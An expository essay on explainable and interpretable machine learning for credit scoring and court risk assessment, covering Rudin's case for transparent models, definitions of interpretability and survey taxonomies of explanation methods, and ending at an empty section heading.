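# Explainable AI and the Case for Transparent Models in Lending and the Courts

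## Scoring models in lending and criminal justice

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how people can understand the outputs of statistical models, especially models too complicated to read. It matters most for high-stakes decisions, those that can seriously affect a person's liberty, health, money or rights. Lending and criminal justice are two of the longest-running examples. Lenders use scoring models to estimate the chance that an applicant will default (fail to repay as agreed). Judges and parole boards use them to estimate the chance that police will arrest someone again after release. The person being scored often cannot find out how the model produced the score.

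Researchers have proposed either keeping the model and adding a separate procedure to explain its outputs, or replacing it with a model that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for readable models wherever the stakes are high. She argues that after-the-fact explanations are often unreliable and that readable models often predict just as well.

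Scoring people for risk is much older than machine learning. Rudin traces it to a model for predicting parole violations that the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928. The model gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks and card issuers had adopted it. Cost was a large part of the attraction, because a scoring model is expensive to build but costs little more to run on a few million applications than on a few hundred.

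### From past cases to a decision

Without a model, a loan officer judges each application by experience, often against a series of requirements such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and failing one can lead to rejection. A scoring model weighs all its inputs together, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. It also treats identical applications identically, which two loan officers may not. The Federal Reserve points out one advantage of loan officers, who may notice a mistake when they read the file.

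To build a model, a lender first gathers a sample of old accounts. For each account, it needs to know whether the borrower defaulted and what information was available beforehand from the loan application and credit record. Defaults are rare, so builders often include extra riskier accounts, and a traditional rule of thumb is to have at least 1,500 defaults. The builders then derive features from these records. A feature is one measured fact about a person, such as income or number of late payments. A credit record can yield hundreds of features, and the builders keep those that best predict default. They then train the model, using a computer procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the predicted risks fit the known outcomes as closely as the form of the model allows. The trained model can use a new applicant's features to calculate a probability of default, or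 a score that represents one.

Models for courts are built the same way, using records of earlier defendants. The features include age and number of previous offences, and the outcome is usually a new arrest within two or three years. Because the records hold arrests, the model predicts arrests, which are not quite the same as crimes.

The most familiar result of this process in the United States is the three-digit FICO score. According to FICO, the company behind it, payment history makes up 35% of the score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. FICO (2026) explains in its guide for consumers that most lenders also consider other information, such as the applicant's income.

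A probability does not yet settle anything. For that the lender needs a cut-off. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is 20% or more. It uses a black box, meaning a model whose workings people cannot follow, and the output depends on two features: whether the person has a late payment on record, and whether the person carries a high credit card balance. (They belong to the two heaviest categories in FICO's list.) There are four possible cases:

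| Late payment | High card balance | Predicted risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | Approve |
| Yes | No | 10% | Approve |
| No | Yes | 10% | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 35% | Refuse |

The applicant in this example has both, so the model returns 35% and the lender refuses the loan. Either fact alone would raise the predicted risk by five percentage points, leaving the applicant well under the cut-off, but together they raise it by thirty. A real model would have far more features, and four rows could not show its whole behaviour. This example is useful because it is small enough for anyone to check a proposed explanation of the refusal against everything the model does.

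The choice of a 20% cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A lender can refuse someone who would have repaid (a false positive, if "positive" means a predicted default) or lend to someone who then defaults (a false negative). If a default loses the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at a risk of exactly 20%. A judge deciding on bail faces the same two kinds of mistake, but the harms are much harder to quantify. A false positive may keep someone in jail who would have stayed out of trouble, and a false negative may release someone who goes on to hurt somebody. Data on past cases can't determine how to weigh those harms against each other, so somebody has to choose.

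### What AUC measures

Since the cut-off is a separate choice, people usually compare models using a measure that does not depend on it, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of defaulters that a model catches against the share of good payers that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from one end of the scale to the other. *Classification*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, explains that the area under it is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In lending, this means that a random defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a random non-defaulter. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

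For example, a model might predict default risks of 35% and 10% for two people who defaulted, and 5%, 5% and 10% for three who repaid. Matching each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in five pairs and ties in the sixth, which counts as half, so the AUC is 5.5 divided by 6, or about 0.92.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Halving every predicted risk in the loan example leaves the four cases in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But the applicant with both marks now has a predicted risk of 17.5%, so the lender approves the loan. A model can therefore rank people well and still give a lender with a fixed cut-off badly wrong probabilities.

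*A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.92 for gradient boosting, which combines many small models, and 0.77 for logistic regression, traditionally the standard method in credit scoring. Logistic regression identified 63% of the defaulters, but only 22% of the people it flagged defaulted. For gradient boosting, both figures were 80%. This is a single comparison, and the gap between the two methods can be much smaller on other data.

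### Five kinds of model

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In symbols, with *p* for the risk of default and *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the two features (1 if present, 0 if absent):

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂

The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of default, and the formula means that each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the other features are. A risk of 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and a risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so a logistic regression that agreed with the black box on the first three rows of the table would multiply the odds by 19/9, a little over two, for each mark. The refused applicant, who has both marks, would then have odds of 19 to 81, which is a risk of 19%, and the lender would approve the loan. The builder would have to add a separate term for the combination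 of the two marks to get anywhere near 35%.

A decision tree is a series of questions with branching answers. Each path ends in a group of similar past cases, and the prediction is the share of that group who defaulted. A tree with a first question about late payments and a second about card balances can reproduce all four rows of the table exactly.

A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds. Training builds the trees one after another, so that each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The standard method is gradient boosting. Anyone can read a single tree, but the prediction depends on all of them.

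A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. Training determines what the middle layers compute, and the resulting quantities usually don't match anything a loan officer would have a name for.

A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights, trained to predict the next piece of a text. It can take a loan application written in ordinary words and produce a decision with reasons, but the reasons are also generated text and may not describe the computation behind the decision.

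*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European bank supervisors held with 13 banks. These banks scored credit mainly with models based on decision trees and used neural networks mainly to detect fraud. None reported using generative AI, which includes large language models, to score credit, according to the European Central Bank's annex *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). The supervisors warn against generalising from so few banks.

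### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin distinguishes two problems covered by the phrase "black box." A model may be too complicated for any human to understand, as neural networks usually are, or it may be proprietary, so that outsiders cannot see it even if it is simple.

When the owner of a complicated model has published it, outsiders at least know which features it uses and its general form, and they can test it on invented cases. With a secret model, they may not even be able to do that. Rudin classes COMPAS, a proprietary questionnaire-based score that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, as secret rather than complicated, because the evidence suggests that people could read the model if its owner released it. FICO's percentages are a partial disclosure. They show borrowers which categories matter most, but nobody could compute a score from them.

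Secrecy and complexity therefore need different remedies. Publishing a secret scorecard would let anyone who can add see how it produces a score. Publishing a model that sums five hundred decision trees would help much less, because the model would be just as hard to follow. Some models are both secret and complicated, and Rudin offers a possible reason. A competitor could easily reconstruct a secret model with only a few features from its outputs, so a vendor whose business depends on secrecy has an incentive to make the model more complicated than the task needs. Rudin's argument does not show how often vendors act on this incentive.

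### Who wants to understand a model

Whether a model is opaque also depends on the person trying to understand it. A lender's developers can inspect the model's weights, which the applicant cannot see. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) propose in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone asking whether a model is interpretable should always ask to whom, and they group the people around a model by role.

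People affected by a decision usually have a practical aim, and the information they need depends on that aim. A refused borrower may want to know what to change to get a lower risk score next time. A defendant may want grounds to challenge the decision, for instance as discriminatory, and so needs to know whether the facts and reasoning behind the score were right.

To decide well, decision-makers need to know when to rely on the score and when to set it aside. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim as appropriate trust and observes that users' needs change over time. A doctor wants an overview of a risk model when first learning to use it, and the reasons for a particular assessment when treating a patient. The same seems true of judges. In Tomsett and colleagues' bail scenario, the judge may both consult the model and make the decision. A bank splits these roles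 between senior staff, who settle how the score leads to a decision, and a customer-facing employee, who passes on the result. The employee the applicant can talk to may therefore know very little about the reasons.

Developers want to find faults and improve performance. Supervisors, auditors and, on appeal, a defendant's lawyers want to establish whether a system complied with the law, sometimes long after the event. Tomsett and colleagues note that the owner must therefore store past decisions with their explanations, or be able to regenerate exactly the explanation that applied at the time. Regenerating it can be difficult if the lender has since retrained its model. Another group, the earlier borrowers and defendants whose records trained the model, tends to be overlooked and may not know that the model exists.

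*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) says that the formal documentation regulators and auditors ask for may conflict with the simplicity ordinary users need. Lenders also worry that applicants who understand the model well will game it. Rudin replies that a model open to gaming was probably badly designed, because raising a credit score ought to mean becoming a better credit risk. This argument is convincing when applicants raise their scores by paying bills on time, but less so when they move a card balance elsewhere for a month before applying.

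*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews with people at organisations that used explanation methods, found that explanations of individual outputs went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. Few explanations reached the people affected by the decisions.

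## What interpretable, explainable and transparent mean

"Interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" have no settled meanings, and the literature uses them for the different things that developers, judges and refused borrowers want from a model. People have complained about this for decades. Yves Kodratoff called interpretability ill-defined in 1994, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers repeatedly called their models interpretable without saying what they meant.

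These definitions are the most useful for lending and the courts. An interpretable model is restricted to a form that lets people read how it reaches its output, so its own workings serve as the explanation. A model is explainable if some procedure can explain its outputs in a way people understand. If that procedure is separate from the model, the result is a post-hoc explanation, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. A transparent model is one whose workings people can follow, though in everyday speech "transparent" can also mean only that the owner has published the model.

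Researchers define "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Suppose a lender scores applications with a neural network and runs a separate procedure that lists reasons for each refusal. By the definitions Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) give in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, this network is explainable but not interpretable. They treat interpretability as passive (how much sense a model makes to an observer as it stands) and explainability as active (any step that clarifies how the model works). Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, say that explainable models that aren't interpretable generally do not exist. For them, a model is interpretable if people can understand or approximate its structure, and explainable if they can also connect that structure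 to what they know about the subject. By their definition, the network would be explainable only if the lender understood it at least partly and could link its behaviour to something known about why borrowers default.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that the network was already explainable. Its weights and calculations, together with the applicant's features, entail the output, and on a standard account in the philosophy of science a sound deduction of this kind is an explanation. A longer deduction is harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They reserve "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people understand better. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, object that computer scientists who work on explainability do not think they already have an explanation that merely needs simplifying.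 Beisbart and Räz would use "interpretation" and "explanation" interchangeably and define both in terms of understanding. That seems right for lending, because a list of several million multiplications is not the kind of explanation an applicant wants.

Authors also disagree about what "transparent" means. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use it as another word for "interpretable". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) calls a model transparent when people understand its mechanism, and interpretable only when they also understand its purpose.

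### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton divides transparency into three properties that someone could check separately.

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and the model's weights in a reasonable time. The four-row loan model easily meets this standard. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but the time people consider reasonable varies much less than model size.

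*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation makes sense on its own. In the logistic regression described earlier, each mark against the applicant multiplies the odds of default by a little over two, which is easy to understand. Lipton warns against trusting such interpretations too much, because a weight depends on which other features are in the model. For example, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

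*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best set of weights. They have no such proof for deep neural networks (those with many layers), even though the training methods work well in practice.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat these properties as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A three-question decision tree whose features are named V1, V2 and V3 is simulatable because anyone could work through it, but it is not decomposable because no part of it would mean anything to them.

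Lipton also points out that people have none of the three properties. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing a loan, but the process that produced those reasons may not be the one that produced the decision. This is an objection to replacing a lender's model with human judgement for the sake of transparency.

### Definitions that depend on the audience or the field

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable AI system as one that produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. They say that even logistic regression, which they class as transparent, may need charts or other post-hoc help before non-experts can follow it. Beisbart and Räz argue that people ask different questions about a model, but that whether someone has properly answered a particular question is a matter of fact, not taste.

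Rudin argues that interpretability means different things in different domains, so no all-purpose definition is possible, but interpretable models usually have some constraint on their form. The constraint may limit the number of features (sparsity), make the score a sum of separate contributions (additivity), or stop the predicted risk from falling as late payments rise (monotonicity). Sparsity is often useful for tables of data such as credit records, because people can handle only about seven things in mind at once.

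*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) turns this view into an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the builder looks for the model *f* that does the following:

minimise Error(*f*) + *C* × Penalty(*f*), subject to Constraint(*f*)

For a scorecard, which adds up points for a few facts about a person, the constraint could be that all points are whole numbers, and the penalty could be the number of features. The number *C* sets how much extra error the builder will accept to remove one feature. According to the paper, builders will revise such choices with experts in the field, and trying to list every possible measure of interpretability is futile.

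The formula doesn't specify the constraint. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) starts from a similar formulation and calls it an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) leaves the question to each industry, where experts list constraints and a model counts as interpretable only if it meets all of them. An auditor could check a model against such a list, but meeting a constraint doesn't necessarily make a model understandable. For example, a sum of five hundred trees can obey the rule about late payments and still be impossible to follow. Rudin allows for this by describing a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, so a lender that calls its model interpretable still has to say where on the spectrum the model falls.

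*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) aims to define interpretability by conditions that people can test. It proposes that a user must be able to predict the model's outputs, that the model must discard information irrelevant to the task, that its variables must mean what people mean by them, and that it must belong to a class of models the user can reason about. Predicting the outputs is necessary but not enough, and checking it case by case quickly becomes impossible. The loan model has four cases, but a model with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰. It is still a hypothesis that the four conditions are sufficient.

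### Testing whether people understand

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. They complain that researchers mostly rely on knowing it when they see it. In a typical paper, researchers declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then look for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose evaluating interpretability at three levels.

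Application-grounded evaluation, the most direct and most expensive kind, tests a model's explanations by having real users do the real task with them. A bank could give loan officers a model with its explanations, count the wrong refusals they catch, and compare that number with the number caught by officers using explanations written by colleagues.

Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, and the participants need not be experts. They might see an explanation and a set of inputs, then predict the model's output or say which change to the inputs would produce a different output.

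In functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features, without testing people. This avoids the expense of human experiments, but it's most appropriate when earlier experiments have shown that people understand models of that kind. Anyone who calls a scorecard interpretable just because it has five lines is assuming that people understand short scorecards, which experiments may not have shown.

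### How the model works and how the world works

Someone who asks why a model predicts default may want to know how the model works or what causes people to default. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to the model. In the loan example, a late payment raises the predicted risk from 5% to 10% for someone with a low card balance. This describes exactly what the model does, but it doesn't show that late payments cause defaults, since losing a job might cause both.

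Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients had in fact died less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, they would have received less of the care that had kept them alive. A perfectly faithful explanation of the model would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor who took this to mean that asthma itself protects patients would have been wrong.

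*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) counts any understandable insight into the data, the model or its output as interpretable machine learning. This broad definition suits scientists, who often study a model to learn about its subject. In lending and the courts, it is safer to treat how a model works and whether it is right as separate questions, because a defendant needs more than an explanation of how a score works to know whether it is right.

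### Five hard cases

When a model is readable in some ways but not in others, its classification depends on the definition. This table shows how five such models do on Lipton's first two tests and whether outsiders can see them.

| Model | Can a person work through it? | Does each part make sense? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with 500 leaves | One path, but not the whole tree | Yes | If published |
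| Linear model with 1,000 features | Only slowly | Yes, with care | If published |
| Five-line scorecard kept as a trade secret | Its owner can | To its owner | No |
| Published neural network | No | Usually only the inputs | Yes |
| Scorecard built on unreadable features | Yes | No | If published |

A decision tree with 500 leaves (end points) contains 499 yes-or-no questions, but if the tree is evenly balanced, each applicant answers only about nine of them. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the work needed for a single prediction. A refused applicant could read the nine or so answers that led to the refusal. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree treats some group badly has to check all 500 leaves, probably with software.

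A person who spent five seconds on each feature of a linear model with 1,000 features would need well over an hour per applicant. Lipton concludes that a very large linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This seems too harsh for some purposes, since a single weight shows how a change in one feature affects the score. But with 1,000 features, many are likely to overlap, and the weights can then be misleading, as in the flu example.

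The secret scorecard is interpretable in form but a black box to everyone outside the company. Gambhir and colleagues class proprietary models as neither interpretable nor explainable when users have no access to them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' audience-based definition handles this case better, because the vendor's staff can interpret the scorecard but the defendant can't.

Outsiders can use the weights of a published neural network to compute any output, but Beisbart and Räz say that even scientists who know all the weights do not understand the network. So many units interact that nobody can easily match their activity to anything recognisable in the data. Size also matters, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a network with a single unit as simulatable.

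The scorecard built on unreadable features is the easiest to mistake for an interpretable model. One line might give 12 points if "factor 3" is above 0.7, where a neural network has computed factor 3 from two years of bank transactions. Anyone can add up the points, but the applicant can't tell what factor 3 is or whether the bank got it wrong. The scorecard still relies on a black box for its inputs, and it fails both Lipton's test of decomposability and Barbiero and colleagues' requirement that variables mean what people mean by them. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the performance of neural networks, which tend to use raw data. Replacing a network with a linear model can therefore make the inputs harder to understand, even though the calculation is easier to follow.

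### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that the search for a definition is largely a distraction. Krishnan contends that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property such as sparsity captures what they mean. Krishnan adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Researchers who treat interpretability as the problem itself overlook other ways to achieve those ends. For example, a bank can look for discrimination by comparing refusals and defaults across groups, without examining how the model works.

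Knowing how a model reached an output also does not justify the output. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, asked why they gave an answer, describes which neurons were firing. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

Part of this is hard to dispute. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that research on fairness and privacy flourished without needing interpretability once people had formally defined them. But a justification still has to have some connection with the decision. Beisbart and Räz accept that people who demand an explanation mostly want a justification, but they argue that giving the reasons for a decision requires some explanation of how it came about. If a bank defends a refusal with a sensible reason that its model never used, the applicant gains nothing by disproving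 that reason.

The best reply to Krishnan is that interpretability may be useful in the way money is. Everything people buy with money can be described without mentioning money, but money is still worth having, especially for needs nobody has foreseen. Doshi-Velez and Kim support this when they argue that explanations are necessary where people cannot fully specify what they want from a system, for instance because they cannot list every way it might fail or because their idea of a fair loan decision is too abstract to write into the program. Krishnan's advice to pursue the goals directly works for goals that someone has already thought of and knows how to test. A doctor able to read the pneumonia model could have noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, whereas someone testing it from outside would first have had to suspect asthma.

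## How surveys classify explanation methods

Researchers publish several hundred papers a year on explaining models, and surveys sort the methods into categories, usually called a taxonomy. There are now many such taxonomies. Speith (2022) knew of six from 2021 alone, and his paper *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss a taxonomy.

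Surveys mostly classify explanation methods in the same three ways: by whether the explanation is built into the model or added afterwards, whether it covers one of the model's outputs or the whole model, and whether the method works on any model or only on one type. They differ much more in how they sort methods by the form of the explanation or by how the method works internally.

### The five axes

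Survey authors often call interpretable models "ante-hoc" explainable, in contrast to "post-hoc". Schwalbe and Finzel add two groups between these. A blended model combines an interpretable part with one that isn't, for example by making a neural network's outputs obey logical rules. A self-explaining model produces an explanation as an extra output. One of their examples is ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by how closely its parts resemble parts of stored examples, such as a sparrow's beak. Another is a system that trains a text generator alongside an image classifier to write a justification for each classification.

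That text generator shows that the label "built in" can be misleading. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) informally describes intrinsic methods as developing the model and its explanations at the same time. The text generator counts as intrinsic by this test. But its training favours sentences that distinguish one class from another, and such a sentence could mention a feature that the classifier ignored. Readers therefore have the same reason to doubt its justification as they would an explanation added later.

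A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the whole model. A partial dependence plot, which is global, shows the model's average output for each value of one feature. If the four kinds of applicant in the loan example are equally common, the plot would show the risk rising from 7.5% without a late payment to 22.5% with one, an increase of 15 percentage points. No individual applicant has that increase, because a late payment adds 5 points for someone with a low card balance and 25 for someone with a high one. The local version, an individual conditional expectation plot, draws separate lines for these two cases, so the refused applicant would see the 25-point increase.

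A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method uses the model's weights or structure. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out that a method's original purpose can be misleading about which kind it is. TREPAN, published in 1996, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network, but it uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it could imitate a boosted-tree model just as well.

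For the refused loan applicant, the output might be two weights that attribute the increase in risk equally to the late payment and the card balance. It might also be a rule ("refuse if both marks are present"), an earlier borrower with the same two marks who defaulted, or a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have led to approval. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sort outputs into numbers, rules, text, pictures and mixtures of these. Schwalbe and Finzel separate the information from its presentation, which seems better because two weights carry the same information whether the lender prints them as numbers or draws them as bars.

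Speith draws on earlier surveys to list five categories of explanation methods, based on how they work. Some methods change the inputs slightly and record the effect on the output. Others use the model's internal structure, most often its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Methods in the other three categories combine several existing explanations, alter the model's architecture to simplify it, or extract examples.

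### What each survey counted

In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues sorted methods by the problem they solve. Of the 54 methods in their main table, 22 imitate or describe a whole black box, 13 show how it behaves without replacing it, and 12 build an interpretable model from the start. Only seven explain single outputs, and five of those work only on images or text. According to the table, the other two, LIME and MES, can explain a single loan refusal. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs around one case, and MES is a rule-based method.

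The largest surveys are broader but less detailed. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) covers 381 papers, including work on how to measure explanations and how people understand them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cover about 400 contributions in two taxonomies, one for machine learning in general and one for deep learning. Schwalbe and Finzel rate how much detail surveys give on each method from 1 to 5, and they give both of these surveys a 1.

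Vilone and Longo describe their search more fully. They searched Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning". This returned several thousand results, of which they judged only the first ten pages relevant. They then followed the references in the papers they found until no new ones turned up, and ended with about 350 papers. They excluded work that was not peer-reviewed and methods that help people understand a model but were not designed for explanation. They sorted the papers into reviews, discussions of concepts, new methods and evaluations, so their survey classifies the literature as well as explanation methods.

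Schwalbe and Finzel merged the terms used in existing surveys of explanation methods into one taxonomy. They scanned the titles of the first 300 results for each search, reviewed more than 70 surveys published up to early 2021, and described more than 50 in detail. They then tried the taxonomy on more than 50 methods. Its top level follows the steps of building an explanation system in order: defining the problem, choosing the properties of the explanation, and measuring the explanation's quality.

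These totals count different things (methods, papers, "contributions", surveys), so nobody can use them to decide which survey is the most complete.

### Where the taxonomies conflict

Speith found four ways of building a taxonomy of explanation methods. Some taxonomies sort methods by how they work, and some by what they produce. Others, including Vilone and Longo's, use several independent dimensions. A fourth group, which includes the taxonomy by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, mixes these approaches. The mixed taxonomies list explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as alternatives, although LIME could go in all four categories.

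Many of the differences between surveys are therefore not real disagreements. Different surveys class LIME as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification or as feature importance, and all three labels are right. "Surrogate" and "simplification" both mean that a simple model stands in for a complicated one, and "feature importance" describes what LIME gives the user.

Surveys disagree about how to classify Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which both give weights to the inputs of a neural network. McDermid and colleagues class Integrated Gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT as perturbation-based, meaning that it works by changing the inputs. Samek and Müller class Integrated Gradients as perturbation-based and DeepLIFT as a method that uses the model's structure. Both labels for Integrated Gradients are partly justified, because the method averages gradients along a path between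 two inputs. But a lender that rents a secret score from a vendor might think it could use Integrated Gradients if it read only that the method works by perturbation. The lender can change the inputs and watch the output, but it can't get the gradients the method needs.

The table places nine methods on the five axes. SHAP divides one output among the features according to fixed principles, and TCAV tests how much a concept chosen by the user affects a neural network's predictions.

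| Method | Built in or added | Covers | Works on | Output | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Built in | Both | Itself | Points | Adds up points for a few facts |
| TREPAN | Added | Whole model | Any model | Decision tree | Trains a tree on the black box's answers |
| Partial dependence plot | Added | Whole model | Any model | Curve | Averages outputs for each value of a feature |
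| LIME | Added | One output | Any model | Weights | Fits a simple model to outputs for altered inputs |
| SHAP | Added | One output | Any model | Weights | Divides the output among the features |
| Integrated Gradients | Added | One output | Neural networks | Weights | Averages gradients along a path |
| TCAV | Added | Disputed | Neural networks | Weight for a concept | Measures the response to a concept inside the network |
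| Counterfactual explanation | Added | One output | Any model, for some versions | Altered case | Finds a change that alters the decision |
| Language model's stated reasons | Unclear | One output | Itself | Text | Generates the reasons as text |

The last three rows fit the categories badly. Speith calls TCAV global, while Schwalbe and Finzel describe it as finding how much a concept contributes to a particular output. TCAV can do both, because a researcher can measure a concept's effect on single cases and then combine the results for a whole class.

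Surveys classify counterfactual explanations differently. One treats them as local explanations, another treats them as explanations by example, and Schwalbe and Finzel give them their own category. Speith criticises this confusion, then puts them under feature relevance. That choice is also awkward, because telling the refused applicant that a low card balance would have led to approval doesn't show how much the balance mattered compared with the late payment.

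The reasons the language model gives are hard to classify even on the most basic axis, because no separate procedure produces them, but they may not reflect how the model reached its output.

### Rudin's objection

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and five colleagues sharply criticize such surveys. They complain that some of the literature is so general that its lessons barely apply to any specific problem, and that some taxonomies miss large parts of the study of interpretable models. They promise not to add "yet another dull taxonomy". The complaint about generality follows from Rudin's view that interpretability depends on the domain. If an interpretable credit model and an interpretable image classifier have little in common, a survey of both can't help much in building either.

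Their more serious objection is that surveys group interpretable models and post-hoc explanations together as alternative tools for explainable AI. They say the two have separate histories, and that explaining a black box can be dangerous in high-stakes decisions in a way that using an interpretable model is not. They add that in most of the literature, researchers assume a black box will be explained and don't ask whether an interpretable model would be as accurate.

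Some surveys have a separate category for interpretable models, so it is too strong to say that surveys in general fail to distinguish them from post-hoc methods. Guidotti and colleagues included one in 2018. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists logistic regression, additive models and decision trees among the interpretable models, and divides post-hoc methods into those based on examples and those based on features. Other surveys blur the line. Vilone and Longo's *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, a follow-up to their earlier review, sorts methods first by the form of the explanation, so "self-explainable and interpretable methods" appear as subsections under both visual and mixed explanations, next to the post-hoc methods.

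The missing topics are easier to explain, and Rudin seems to be right about them. Papers on interpretable models, Rudin notes, often don't have "interpretable" or "explainable" in the title, so an initial search for those words will miss many of them. Following references recovers some, but Vilone and Longo's rule against methods not designed for explanation could then exclude others, such as a paper on a better way to fit a short scorecard by a statistician who was thinking only about prediction.

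Later authors have partly answered the complaint about generality by writing surveys for individual fields. Schwalbe and Finzel list such surveys for medicine, language processing and recommendation systems, but none for lending or the courts. The closest they list is a general survey by Islam and colleagues that demonstrates many methods on a credit-scoring case.

Nobody has fully answered whether the black box is necessary. Schwalbe and Finzel do include an interpretable model as an option when defining the problem, before anyone chooses an explanation. Speith suggests a series of questions for choosing a method, which could begin with whether the system already exists or still has to be designed. This is a sensible place to start, because a lender designing a new system can still choose an interpretable model. But classifying methods can't show whether such a model would predict as well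 as an opaque one on that lender's data. Speith says interpretable models do not commonly match the accuracy of opaque ones, and mentions Rudin's disagreement in a footnote.

### Language models and mechanistic interpretability

These surveys mostly describe models that turn an input into a class or a number. A large language model can also write out reasons, either before or after its decision. Reasons written first become part of the text from which the model produces the decision, so they may have affected it, whereas reasons written afterwards can't have. Even when the reasons come first, other parts of the computation may have mattered more. None of the five axes covers this order, but a bank would need to know it before treating a model's stored reasons as an account of why an applicant was refused.

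Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, fits the older schemes somewhat better. Guidotti and colleagues have a category for methods that look at which units in a network become active, and one of its three entries concerns a network that processes text. Schwalbe and Finzel go further and separate explanations of a model's processing from explanations of its inner representation, or how it encodes what it has learned. Researchers can study this representation in single units, directions that combine many units, or whole layers. For example, Network Dissection matches single filters (units that detect patterns in an image) with concepts such as a colour or a material, while Net2Vec looks for concepts spread over several filters.

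Finding where a network represents something doesn't show how the network uses it. If a researcher found a direction inside a credit model that corresponds to unstable employment, they would still have to trace or test its effect on the output to show that it contributed to a refusal. Mechanistic interpretability aims to connect what a network represents with how it processes that information, so it falls on both sides of Schwalbe and Finzel's division.

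### Choosing a method for a lender or a court

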